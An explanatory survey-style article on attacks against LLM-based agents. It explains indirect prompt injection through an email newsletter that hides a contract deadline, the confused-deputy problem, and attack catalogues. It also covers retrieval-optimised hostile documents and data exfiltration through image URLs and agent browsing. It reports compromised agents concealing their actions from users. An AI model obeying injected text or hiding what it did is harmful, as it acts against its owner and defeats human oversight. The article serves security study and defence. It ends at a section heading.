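# Adversarial attacks on LLM-based language agents, and why safety understanding lags their deployment

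## What a language agent is, and how attacking one differs from attacking a chat model

A language agent is a system in which a large language model carries out a task step by step, using software tools. The model is the same kind of program that answers questions in a chat window, but the software around it turns some of its output into operations (sending an email, opening a web page, running code) and feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. People use agents to write programs, sort correspondence, shop and fill in forms. An adversarial attack on an agent is a deliberate attempt to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator, usually by tampering with something the model reads. Mo, Liao and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *A Trembling House of Cards?*, that such composite systems are harder to secure than a model on its own, because an attacker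 can attack each part and each combination of parts.

### The agent loop

An imaginary assistant has access to its owner's inbox and calendar, a long-term memory where it keeps notes between conversations, and a document tool from an outside company. The owner types a request to check the inbox and say what is urgent.

The assistant deals with this by going round a loop. Everything the model receives at one step, text and images alike, makes up its context. Write $h_t$ for the history that fills the context at step $t$: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, and every past action with its result. From $h_t$ the model chooses an action $a_t$. This is either a tool call, meaning a structured request that other software carries out, or a final reply to the user. After a tool call the software returns a result, the observation $o_t$, and both join the history:

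$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the whole decision procedure, not just the model. In *ANGLER*, a study of attacks on web-browsing agents, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also count the prompts, the form in which the agent sees a page, the actions it can take and the limit on its steps, so they attribute their results to the complete configuration. (They also write the user's goal and the latest page view separately from the history, a difference only in notation.) In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add two optional stages before the tool call, retrieving documents from a database and reasoning in writing. Retrieval is also how the assistant's old notes get back into its context.

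For the inbox request, $h_1$ holds only the system prompt and the owner's words. Action $a_1$ fetches the unread messages from the mail server, and $o_1$ is their full text. So at the second step, the model chooses its action based on text written by people whom neither the owner nor the developer has vetted.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads its context as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers use role tags to mark which parts come from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give these sources different levels of authority. System prompts take priority over user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. But the tags are also tokens, and the model follows these priorities only as well as it has learned to.

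SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the field's contents separate from the command, so the database engine can never treat them as instructions. David C (2025), writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models cannot enforce this separation because all they do with text is predict the next token. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

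Measurements in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) also support this. The paper introduced the first score for how well a model separates the two. None of the nine models it tested had a dedicated mechanism for this, and neither better prompts nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated them reliably and remained useful.

More recently, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers, called role probes, on a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags, so the probes could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then put user messages from real conversations inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when an attacker hides a command in a web page. If the tags determined how the model represents a text, the probes should have classified these messages as tool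 output. Instead, they gave "user" an average probability of 76–88% across four models, which suggests that the models represent text that sounds like a user as user text, even inside tool tags.

Attacks succeed more often when the model misreads the hostile command as coming from its user. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command fixed and varying the framing around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the "user" measure and 70% of the time when it scored highest. They conclude that models that resist injections do so by recognising familiar attack patterns, without grasping where a text comes from. That goes somewhat beyond the measurements, because it assumes these are the only two ways to resist, and the probes cover only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.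 For those models, the narrower finding that a tool label does not stop them from treating text as their user's words is well supported.

### Kinds of attack, and who mounts them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a drug. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, concerns whose instructions the model follows. In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the hostile instructions. In indirect prompt injection, somebody places them in content the agent reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

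Jailbreaks and injections overlap, since a web page can contain a jailbreak, but an injection often doesn't need one. For example, an injection might tell a mail assistant to mark an email as read. The action is wrong only because the owner didn't want it. It is otherwise a normal task for a mail assistant, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't teach it to refuse this one.

Researchers usually assume that an outside attacker controls only some of the content an agent reads, such as an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or the result of a tool call. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do chemistry and materials research, the outsider can write to tool results, retrieved snippets and persistent memory, but cannot change the model's weights, the system prompt or the user's task. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) confines the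 attacker to one visible image region on a web page.

A malicious user has more opportunity to attack, because they write the request, read each reply and can try again over many turns. They typically want something that their own permissions or the operator's rules don't allow.

Suppliers provide part of the agent: the model, its training data, a tool, or a skill (a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads to do a kind of task). Their text or code is in place before the user types anything, and it is present in every task that uses that part. Wang and colleagues class training data and retrieval databases as only partially trusted, but note that most studies trust them.

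For the assistant, the outsider is anyone who knows the owner's email address, the user is the owner, and the suppliers include the company that provides the document tool. Agents that exceed their authority without an outside attacker are a different problem.

### The email about the contract

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario they built for a public attack competition. An assistant is summarizing a user's unread messages, one of which looks like a marketing newsletter. The body of that message contains a passage telling the assistant to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary.

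At step 1 the assistant fetches the mail, and $o_1$ brings in the newsletter along with the genuine deadline message. At step 2 the model, working from $h_2$, should write its summary. If the injection succeeds, $a_2$ is instead a tool call that marks the deadline message as read. The mail server executes the call because it is valid and comes from an authorized account. At step 3 the assistant writes a friendly list of what needs attention today but leaves out the contract. The owner reads the list and closes the window, and the deadline message no longer shows as unread in the inbox.

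Suppose the owner instead pastes the same newsletter into a chat model that has no tools and asks whether it contains anything urgent. The passage may mislead this model just as badly and produce an odd answer, perhaps a claim to have marked something as read. But the model cannot change the mailbox. The deadline message is not in its context, and the owner can reread the newsletter they pasted.

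The competition made things easy for the attacker, who saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact tool call to aim for. A stranger sending newsletters would have to guess that a contract deadline exists, but the other party to the contract would already know about it.

### What changes once the model can act

Someone who jailbreaks a chat model is usually its user, so a provider can look for the attack in what that user writes. An attack on a language agent can come from someone other than the user. If the user's own request is innocent, a filter on user requests would not detect the attack.

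According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a manipulated prompt that would make a chat model produce incorrect text can make an agent with tools take incorrect actions, which do more damage when the agent has broader or longer-lived permissions than its task requires. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. That is fairly limited for an assistant that can only read mail and talk to its owner, but if the assistant can also send mail, the worst case includes forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger.

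A third difference comes from the loop. Because $h_{t+1}$ contains $o_t$, a hostile observation and the actions it has already caused stay in the history at every later step unless the software trims it. One piece of text therefore gives the attacker several chances, and the attacker can build on early success. Some of the attacks that Huang and colleagues test work in two stages, with a planted button that takes the agent to a second page containing more injected content. The loop can also help the defender, because an agent may notice a mistake and reverse it. Huang and colleagues check separately for harmful changes that have disappeared by the end of a run.

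Attacks on agents can also have longer-lasting effects. A chat model without a memory feature starts each conversation afresh, so hostile text in one conversation doesn't affect the next. The assistant leaves changes in the mailbox, and possibly in its own memory. If the newsletter had led it to save a note that mail about the contract is unimportant, it could retrieve that note weeks later during an unrelated task, even after the newsletter was gone.

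The owner sees very little of this. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so in practice an attack stays hidden as long as the final reply doesn't reveal it. The attacker can also try to dictate that reply, as in the newsletter example. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) checked whether compromised agents tell their users. In its runs with frontier models, only one attack succeeded, and in that run the agent sent the data out and reported only that the user's task was complete. One case cannot establish a rate, but we would expect this behaviour when the same hostile text influences both what the agent does and what it reports.

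### The confused deputy

In computer security, the assistant's predicament is called the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. Its operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

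Every piece of code had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, but no way to specify which one to use for each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would supply one for the debugging output, and the compiler would use that capability to write there instead of its own permissions.

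The assistant likewise holds authority from its owner and uses it at the request of a stranger. In the words of *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists what is new: the agent's decisions depend on its prompt and on chance, authority passes along a chain of people, services and sub-agents, and the hostile request arrives inside a document rather than as an explicit call to the system. In its worked example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the job was read-only. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that the request originated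 in an email.

Hardy's compiler had no way to specify whose authority it was using. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a language agent has trouble identifying what its user meant, because it cannot reliably distinguish a request to open a web page from instructions on that page. This limits how much of Hardy's remedy applies to agents. An assistant without permission to change the mailbox could not have hidden the deadline message, whatever instructions the newsletter contained. But if the owner also wants it to tidy the inbox, it needs that permission, and the component that the attacker has misled decides how to use it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends that designers limit the damage rather than rely on a cure.

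*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy attack" more narrowly, for attacks in which the user lacks a permission that the agent has. For example, an employee asks for everybody's salary, and the agent fetches the figures with its own access to the personnel database. Here the attacker is the user, and no hidden text is needed. The broader sense also covers the newsletter attack, in which the sender uses the owner's authority.

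### Three levels of success

An agent's output passes through several stages before it has any effect, so "the attack worked" can mean different things. The hostile text may change only the response, meaning what the model writes. It may change the plan or action, so that the model issues a tool call the attacker wanted. Or it may have system impact, meaning a verified unauthorised change in the world, such as a message being marked as read.

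*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey concerned with agents that control robots, gives formulas for the upper two levels. An attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Out of $N$ test tasks, let $n_{\text{plan}}$ be the number in which the agent's plan serves the attacker's goal, and $n_{\text{end}}$ the number in which the final outcome does:

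$$\text{planning ASR} = \frac{n_{\text{plan}}}{N}, \qquad \text{execution ASR} = \frac{n_{\text{end}}}{N}$$

Dividing the execution rate by the planning rate gives a rough idea of how often a hijacked plan gets as far as the world.

Liu and colleagues measured all three levels in one experiment. They trained image patches to make a model write a harmful terminal command when it viewed a screenshot of a web page containing them, and ran 600 cases on agents with five openly available models. The model wrote the target command in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software recognised it as the intended action in 47.0%. The intended change, such as a copied key file or a stopped service, occurred in 20.3%. A command could fail late because, for example, the wrong window was active or the steps came in the wrong order. The first figure alone would overstate the real effect about fourfold. The absolute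 rates call for some caution because the researchers trained each patch on the same model it attacked, which an outsider cannot ordinarily do with a closed commercial system.

Other studies measure success differently. Huang and colleagues record whether an agent clicks on the planted button separately from whether the attacker's goal is in force at the end of the run, which they determine from the state of the website. Dziemian and colleagues mostly score the agent's actions rather than their outcome. Software compares the agent's tool calls with the target call, and a second judge grades the reply for concealment. How far an attack got is also separate from how much harm it did. If a summary omits the deadline, the owner could lose the contract even if the mailbox never changed.

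Errors in the test can be large enough to hide all of these distinctions. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* re-examined a reported attack success rate of 62.8% against llama3.1:8b, a small open model, and traced most of it to hostile text that had never reached the model and to a faulty scoring rule. In the corrected test, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none.

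## What attacks have been catalogued, and which have been tested

The newsletter attack is one of dozens that researchers have described, often before anyone had tried them on an agent. Mo and colleagues call their February 2024 position paper the first systematic effort to map attacks on language agents. It describes twelve hypothetical scenarios.

### Twelve hypothetical scenarios

Mo and colleagues divide an agent into three components. Perception takes in text, images and sound. The Brain handles reasoning and planning, using two kinds of memory. Working memory is their term for the model's ability to learn a pattern from examples in its context. Long-term memory includes both an external database and what the model's parameters retain from training. Action covers tool use and, in a robot, physical movement.

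The running example is ULTRON, an imaginary assistant that browses the web, talks to users and other agents, calls outside tools and can operate a robot. If its owner wanted a cheap weekend flight, ULTRON would check the owner's preferences, compare airlines' websites, book a seat and put the trip in the calendar.

| No. | Component attacked | Entry point | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
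| 1 | Perception | Product descriptions and reviews | Inflates claims and posts fake praise so that the agent recommends poor goods |
| 2 | Perception | Product images | Retouches pictures or hides instructions in the background |
| 3 | Brain: planning | Feedback from a web page | Has the page respond with a request for a password |
| 4 | Brain: planning | The task itself | Gets a harmful task done as a series of innocent-looking steps |
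| 5 | Brain: working memory | Examples supplied with uploaded files | Forges a dialogue in which security agents agree to skip a malware check |
| 6 | Brain: working memory | Examples supplied with a request | Forges a debate that ends with the agents admitting a forbidden connection |
| 7 | Brain: long-term memory | The model's parameters | Uses a backdoor to produce a wrong medical diagnosis |
| 8 | Brain: long-term memory | Documents in a database | Plants biased material about an election |
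| 9 | Action: tools | A tool's documentation | Adds an instruction to send the user's browsing history elsewhere |
| 10 | Action: tools | Text inserted into the input | Makes the agent place an order instead of checking a balance |
| 11 | Action: tools | An insecure outside tool | Intercepts bank details in transit |
| 12 | Action: robot | The user's spoken or typed command | Names a sink that doesn't exist, so the robot knocks over a fountain |

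Some of these problems predate language agents. Fake reviews mislead human shoppers too, and an unencrypted connection to a bank endangers any program that uses it. Scenario 10 can happen without an attacker if the agent misreads the request. Other scenarios depend on how agents work. For example, an agent reads a tool's documentation to decide what to call, which ordinary software never does.

Mo and colleagues mostly cite attacks on plain language models as evidence. They support the forged dialogues in scenarios 5 and 6 with studies in which a few misleading examples made a model misclassify text or drop its refusals. None of those studies attacked a team of security agents. The more direct precedents were *Evil Geniuses* and *PsySafe*, which jailbroke groups of cooperating agents, and a 2023 study that used indirect prompt injection against applications built on language models, including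 Bing Chat.

An agent probably inherits the weaknesses of the language model it contains, but how much harm follows is less certain. In the screenshot experiment described earlier, most of the harmful commands the model wrote never had their intended effect.

The paper uses these scenarios to argue that there is a "surprisingly large gap" between how fast and widely people build and deploy agents and how well we understand the risks. Most of its evidence had to come from plain models, which does suggest that understanding was limited in early 2024. Its evidence on deployment is weaker. It cites the hundreds of thousands of stars that developers had given two agent projects, LangChain and AutoGPT, on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars measure interest rather than use.

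Sorting attacks by component helps a developer see which part to inspect, but it can separate attacks that enter by the same route. Scenarios 1 to 3 all begin with website content, but the third is listed under planning because that is the component it disrupts.

### Catalogues for builders and defenders

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of risks for agents in December 2025. The ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

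These entries describe different kinds of things. Goal hijack is something an attacker achieves, the supply chain is a way in, and a cascading failure is a way for damage to spread. An agent can go rogue without an attacker. One incident can therefore fit several entries. The newsletter attack hijacks the assistant's goal, misuses its mail tool and exploits the owner's trust in a tidy summary. The overlap matters little to a company using the list as a checklist, but it makes the list a poor basis for counting attacks.

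The announcement describes its ten entries as "not theoretical risks". It names an incident for six of them, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. It names none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or exploitation of human trust. It also does not separate attacks by criminals from demonstrations by researchers. The list reflects the professional judgement of hundreds of contributors and a board of expert reviewers, but the announcement gives no incident counts to support the selection.

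MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much larger catalogue called ATLAS, which covers attacks on all kinds of AI systems. The 2026.07 edition (MITRE, 2026) groups techniques under sixteen tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as gathering information, gaining initial access, keeping a foothold or stealing data. This grouping suits attacks with several stages. For example, if the sender of the newsletter first found out about the contract deadline, that would be reconnaissance, and the email itself would be initial access.

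Techniques specific to agents are a recent addition. Zenity, a security vendor, reports contributing to fourteen of them, counting sub-techniques. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* closely fits the assistant. It covers manipulating an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently, through either its memory or earlier messages in the same thread. If the newsletter led the assistant to save a note that contract mail is unimportant, that would be the memory variant.

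ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The OWASP announcement does not make this distinction.

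However, the grade applies to the technique as a whole. For instance, collecting published models and datasets to prepare an attack is graded "Realized" and tagged as relevant to predictive, generative and agentic AI. An incident involving any one of these would justify the grade, so the grade does not show that anyone has used the technique against an agent.

Defenders can also use the catalogue to find steps that many attacks share. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could stop several attacks. In May, MITRE (2026) described software that replays attacks against AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Defenders can use such software to test whether a catalogued attack works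 on their own system.

### What the academic surveys count

Academic surveys sort papers, so they can also show which areas researchers have focused on. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They use three layers like those of Mo and colleagues and add a fourth for interaction between agents. The perception layer accounts for 66% of the papers and the action layer for 4.7%, or four papers. Hossain and colleagues call this distribution misaligned with real-world risk.

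The imbalance partly reflects how the papers were classified. Hossain and colleagues recorded a primary type of vulnerability for each paper, and they place prompt injection in the perception layer. A study in which a hidden instruction makes an agent misuse its mail tool would therefore normally count towards perception, although the harm occurs through action. A survey of papers also cannot show how research compares with real-world risk without a separate measure of that risk. Another reason for caution about the literature is that real-world applicability scored lowest of the four qualities the reviewers rated, at 2.9 out of 5.

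They also report 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper. Wang and colleagues surveyed only prompt injection and collected 78 papers on attacks and defences. Of these, 37 present attacks, so the balance looks close to even. The ratio evidently depends on how researchers search for and classify papers.

Wang and colleagues classify attacks mainly by how the attacker produces the hostile text. In 23 of the 37 attack papers they surveyed, people or models write it using rules of thumb, and in 14 an algorithm searches for wording that works. This separates attacks that take little effort from those that need many queries or access to the model's internals, but it gives little information about what happens after the text succeeds. The survey also includes attacks on plain models and on applications such as translators, because Wang and colleagues reasoned that attackers could use them against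 agents. Mo and colleagues made the same inference from models to agents two years earlier.

*LLM agents security duality* sorts threats by origin: flaws inside the agent, outside attackers, and interactions with tools or other agents. It argues that existing catalogues describe threats but don't explain enough about why they recur, and traces 17 families of threat to six underlying mechanisms. One is "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep commands separate from data.

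A list of mechanisms helps designers because one fix might address several attacks. But the survey gives indirect injection and jailbreaking the same main mechanism, which is debatable. A user who jailbreaks an agent is entitled to give it instructions. The agent fails by following a forbidden instruction, and better separation of commands from data would not necessarily prevent that.

### A description in four parts

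Each of these schemes makes one feature of an attack prominent. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, published in September, try to keep several features in view at once. They reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and left out attacks on plain models unless the attack exploited, affected or was tested through something specific to agents, such as tools or persistent memory. They describe each threat $\mathcal{T}$ with four sets of labels:

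$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the surface affected, $\mathcal{B}$ the boundary crossed, $\mathcal{P}$ the security property violated, and $\mathcal{A}$ the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat. A trust boundary is a point at which information or authority passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. The newsletter attack can be classified as follows:

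| Part | Labels available | Newsletter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Goal and state; reasoning and planning; memory and knowledge; action and tools; policy and logic; infrastructure; supply chain; governance and oversight | Reasoning and planning; action and tools |
| Boundary | Human–agent; agent–agent; agent–tool or service; agent–environment; interfaces with infrastructure, suppliers and governance | Agent–tool |
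| Property | Integrity of goals, of state and knowledge, of action and authorisation, or of interaction and trust; oversight and accountability; confidentiality; availability; physical safety | Goal integrity; action and authorisation integrity; oversight and accountability |
| Architecture tested | Single agent; hierarchy; pipeline; collaborating peers; dynamic or graph-based group; multi-agent system of unclear form | Single agent |

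Most of these labels follow Baek and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo, a test environment in which hostile instructions arrive in the results of tool calls. The boundary is agent–tool because the email reaches the assistant through its mail tool, whoever wrote it. The oversight label is added here because the assistant's summary hides the change from the owner.

The label "interaction and trust integrity" could also apply, because the assistant obeys a stranger as if the stranger were its owner. Baek and colleagues give that label to the family of attacks that includes indirect injection, but not to their AgentDojo example, so applying the labels evidently involves some judgement.

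Describing attacks in four parts helps distinguish those that are alike in only one respect. Baek and colleagues compare AiTM, an attack that alters messages between agents to change their answers, with MAMA, a study in which one agent extracts personal data from another. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, so a catalogue sorted by entry point would group them together. But AiTM violates the integrity of the agents' goals, while the attack in MAMA violates confidentiality, and a defence against one may do nothing to stop the other.

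The description does not record the order of events. If the newsletter also caused the assistant to save a false note, the classification would gain "memory and knowledge" as a surface and "state and knowledge integrity" as a property. An attack that began with a false note and only later reached the mail tool could receive the same labels. The description also omits what the attacker knows, what access they have and how long the effect lasts, which Baek and colleagues ask researchers to report separately.

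This scheme gives 32 threat families in three groups. Fifteen concern an agent's functions, such as planning, memory and tool use. Eleven concern its interactions with people, tools, other agents and its surroundings, and six concern the systems around it, such as infrastructure, suppliers and human oversight. The groups are for readability. The families overlap, so 32 is not a count of separate attacks. For example, a hostile instruction in a tool's description fits both "tool and inventory poisoning" and "metadata and response manipulation".

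### What researchers have tested

The 32 families can include threats that nobody has tested. To find out what researchers had tested, Baek and colleagues selected 22 studies that ran at least one concrete attack on an agent, described the attacker and the outcome in enough detail, and released code, attack texts, data or evaluation scripts. They also examined 11 benchmarks, which are reusable sets of tasks and attacks. Ten of these come from the 22 studies, so the two sets are largely the same evidence.

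| Evidence examined by Baek and colleagues | Number |
|---|---|
| Studies with public artefacts | 22 |
| – testing single agents | 16 |
| – testing several agents together | 6 |
| – evaluating a defence | 7 |
| Benchmarks | 11 |
| – using single agents | 10 |

Most of the tested attacks are prompt injections, jailbreaks, poisoned memories and attacks through tools. Fewer tests cover attacks that defeat human oversight, failures of the surrounding systems, and compromise that persists across sessions. The seven defence evaluations vary in what they cover, and the figure does not show whether the attackers adapted to the defence.

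These counts describe a selection of 22 studies, and Baek and colleagues warn repeatedly that they do not show what the whole field has neglected. Requiring public artefacts makes the experiments easier to inspect, but it excludes well-documented work that released none and would also exclude companies' private tests of their own agents. The presence of code does not mean that anyone has reproduced the results. The counts establish only that these studies contain far more about one agent working alone than about several working together.

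Still, several of the scenarios that Mo and colleagues imagined for ULTRON in early 2024 now have close counterparts among tested attacks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo put hostile instructions in what tools return, much as scenario 3 puts them in a web page's response. AgentPoison plants entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base (scenario 8), BadAgent builds a backdoor into the model (scenario 7), and MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions (scenario 9).

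Other scenarios, including the fake product reviews, the intercepted bank details and the robot at the fountain, have no close counterpart among the 22. SafeAgentBench, the one benchmark from outside the 22, covers robots, but it tests whether they carry out hazardous tasks rather than whether a false description can mislead them.

### What a catalogue can establish

A catalogue entry shows that an attack is conceivable or, if a study or incident supports it, that someone has made it work at least once under particular conditions. This helps developers who would not otherwise have thought of the attack. The "Realized" grade in ATLAS provides the strongest evidence because it is based on a real incident, but a single incident is enough for an attack to receive that grade.

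An attack's likelihood depends on how many people attempt it, how many agents they target, and how often they succeed. None of these catalogues includes a count of real-world attempts. The number of papers on an attack is a poor substitute, since researchers may prefer attacks that are easy to set up or score. A family of attacks with few studies may be rare, hard to test, or new.

The classification also doesn't measure how harmful an attack is. If the newsletter had hidden a lunch invitation instead of the contract deadline, the assistant would have made the same tool call, and all four parts of the classification would be the same.

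## Hostile content in what the agent reads and sees

The newsletter attack is an indirect prompt injection, a kind of attack that Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recounts how hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its system rules. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake's group and a second group with introducing the idea.

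### Five stages

The attacker first has to place the text somewhere. The agent then has to retrieve it, the model has to treat it as an instruction, and the resulting tool call has to go through. If the attacker wants to steal something, the data also has to get out. The chance of a successful theft is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{placed}) \cdot P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{placed}) \cdot P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved}) \cdot P(\text{acted} \mid \text{obeyed}) \cdot P(\text{sent out} \mid \text{acted})$$

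Each factor is the probability that a stage succeeds, given that the earlier stages succeeded. An experimenter who pastes hostile text directly into the model's context sets the first two factors to 1 and measures only the rest.

An attacker can place text in an inbox with one email, and on a web page through a review, a comment or a job advertisement. The owner of a site can write anything anywhere on it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

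Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections, and only 1.8% were in comments or other user posts. Many of the injections had little to do with theft. In a slightly larger collection of 15,387, which included results from two other search services, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify bots, and about 1,500 to promote someone's reputation.

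The archive injections came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000, although Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread. The true number is probably higher, because a search for stock phrases would miss injections written as ordinary business requests, which may also be the better attacks.

### Getting retrieved

The newsletter easily gets into the assistant's context because the owner asks for all unread mail. If the owner instead asks how to claim travel expenses, the assistant searches thousands of old messages and reads only the few that match best. Such searches commonly use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software compares the question's numbers with those of each message and returns the closest. A message that only tells the model to ignore everything else has little to do with travel expenses, so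 genuine emails will rank above it.

Most tests skip the problem of getting a hostile document retrieved, according to Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They took 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and chose 100 questions for each. For every question they added one hostile document, which never appeared among the top five results without special preparation.

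They then put a short string of words $x$ in front of the hostile text $D_{adv}$ to bring it closer to the question $q$. With $E$ for the embedding model, the quantity to maximise is

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, D_{adv})\big)$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. With prefixes of 5 to 10 tokens, the hostile document reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens for a rate that was typically above 80%. The size of a collection made no visible difference. What mattered was how many genuine documents closely matched the question.

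The attacker needs to anticipate the question, since each prefix targets one, and make a good guess at the embedding model. A prefix built on one small open model worked on OpenAI's embedding model only 10% of the time. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

Next they tried the whole sequence on an email agent. Its mailbox held the real emails of an employee of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and it could search mail, send mail, list contacts and run Python code. They wrote one hostile email for each of ten plausible questions and repeated every test five times. The table compares runs in which the hostile text was already in the context with runs in which the agent had to find it. In the second kind of run, the email began with an optimised prefix and a copy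 of the question.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, text already present | GPT-4o, text retrieved | GPT-4o-mini, text already present | GPT-4o-mini, text retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 4% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 77% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
| Email every contact | 100% | 98% | 47% | 84% |
| Run a script that steals login keys | 2% | 2% | 4% | 22% |

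The search returned the hostile email in at least 98% of these runs, so the large differences between goals arise later. GPT-4o almost always emailed every contact but hardly ever ran the script. Chang and colleagues suggest that it was wary of text that looked openly harmful and willing to complete routine email work. That fits the earlier point that an injection often asks for something the agent does every day. (Their headline figure of 80% for stealing keys comes from a group of agents working together.)

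Testing with the text already present gave a fair estimate for some goals and a poor one for others, though with only ten questions, the smaller differences could easily be chance. The optimised prefix was less necessary than the document tests suggest, since a copy of the question alone got the email retrieved every time for three of the four types of attack tested on the single agent. Both models are well behind current ones, so the retrieval results are likely to stay relevant longer than the success rates.

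### Obeying, acting and sending data out

Once hostile text is in the context, the model may not follow it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections like those they had found. Each page came in one of four forms, from plain extracted text to markup. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Plain text lacks the markup that shows a model whether a sentence sits in a comment or a header. Most of these injections came from a few recurring templates, and site owners may never have tested them on a model, so a determined attacker would probably get higher compliance.

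Even when a model obeys a hostile instruction, the agent may not carry it out. The agent may lack the tool the attacker wants, the call may be malformed, or the software may ask the user for approval first. In the screenshot experiment described earlier, most of the attacks that got the model to write the harmful command failed at this stage.

To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out of the agent. Many agents can't email a stranger, but their replies can include images, and an image's address can contain data. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the full address, including any data the agent put there, to the server that hosts the image. Software can prevent this by loading images only from approved sites, provided that none of those sites will pass the data on. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison describes how the email assistant Superhuman AI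 allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A hostile email made the assistant send content from dozens of other emails to the attacker's form, which stored the data in its address. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

Some agents fetch web pages from the provider's own servers, so the data never passes through the user's machine. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, exploited this. Invisible instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, add it to a web address, and visit that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests, and that a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers could not have seen it.

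### Finding text that works

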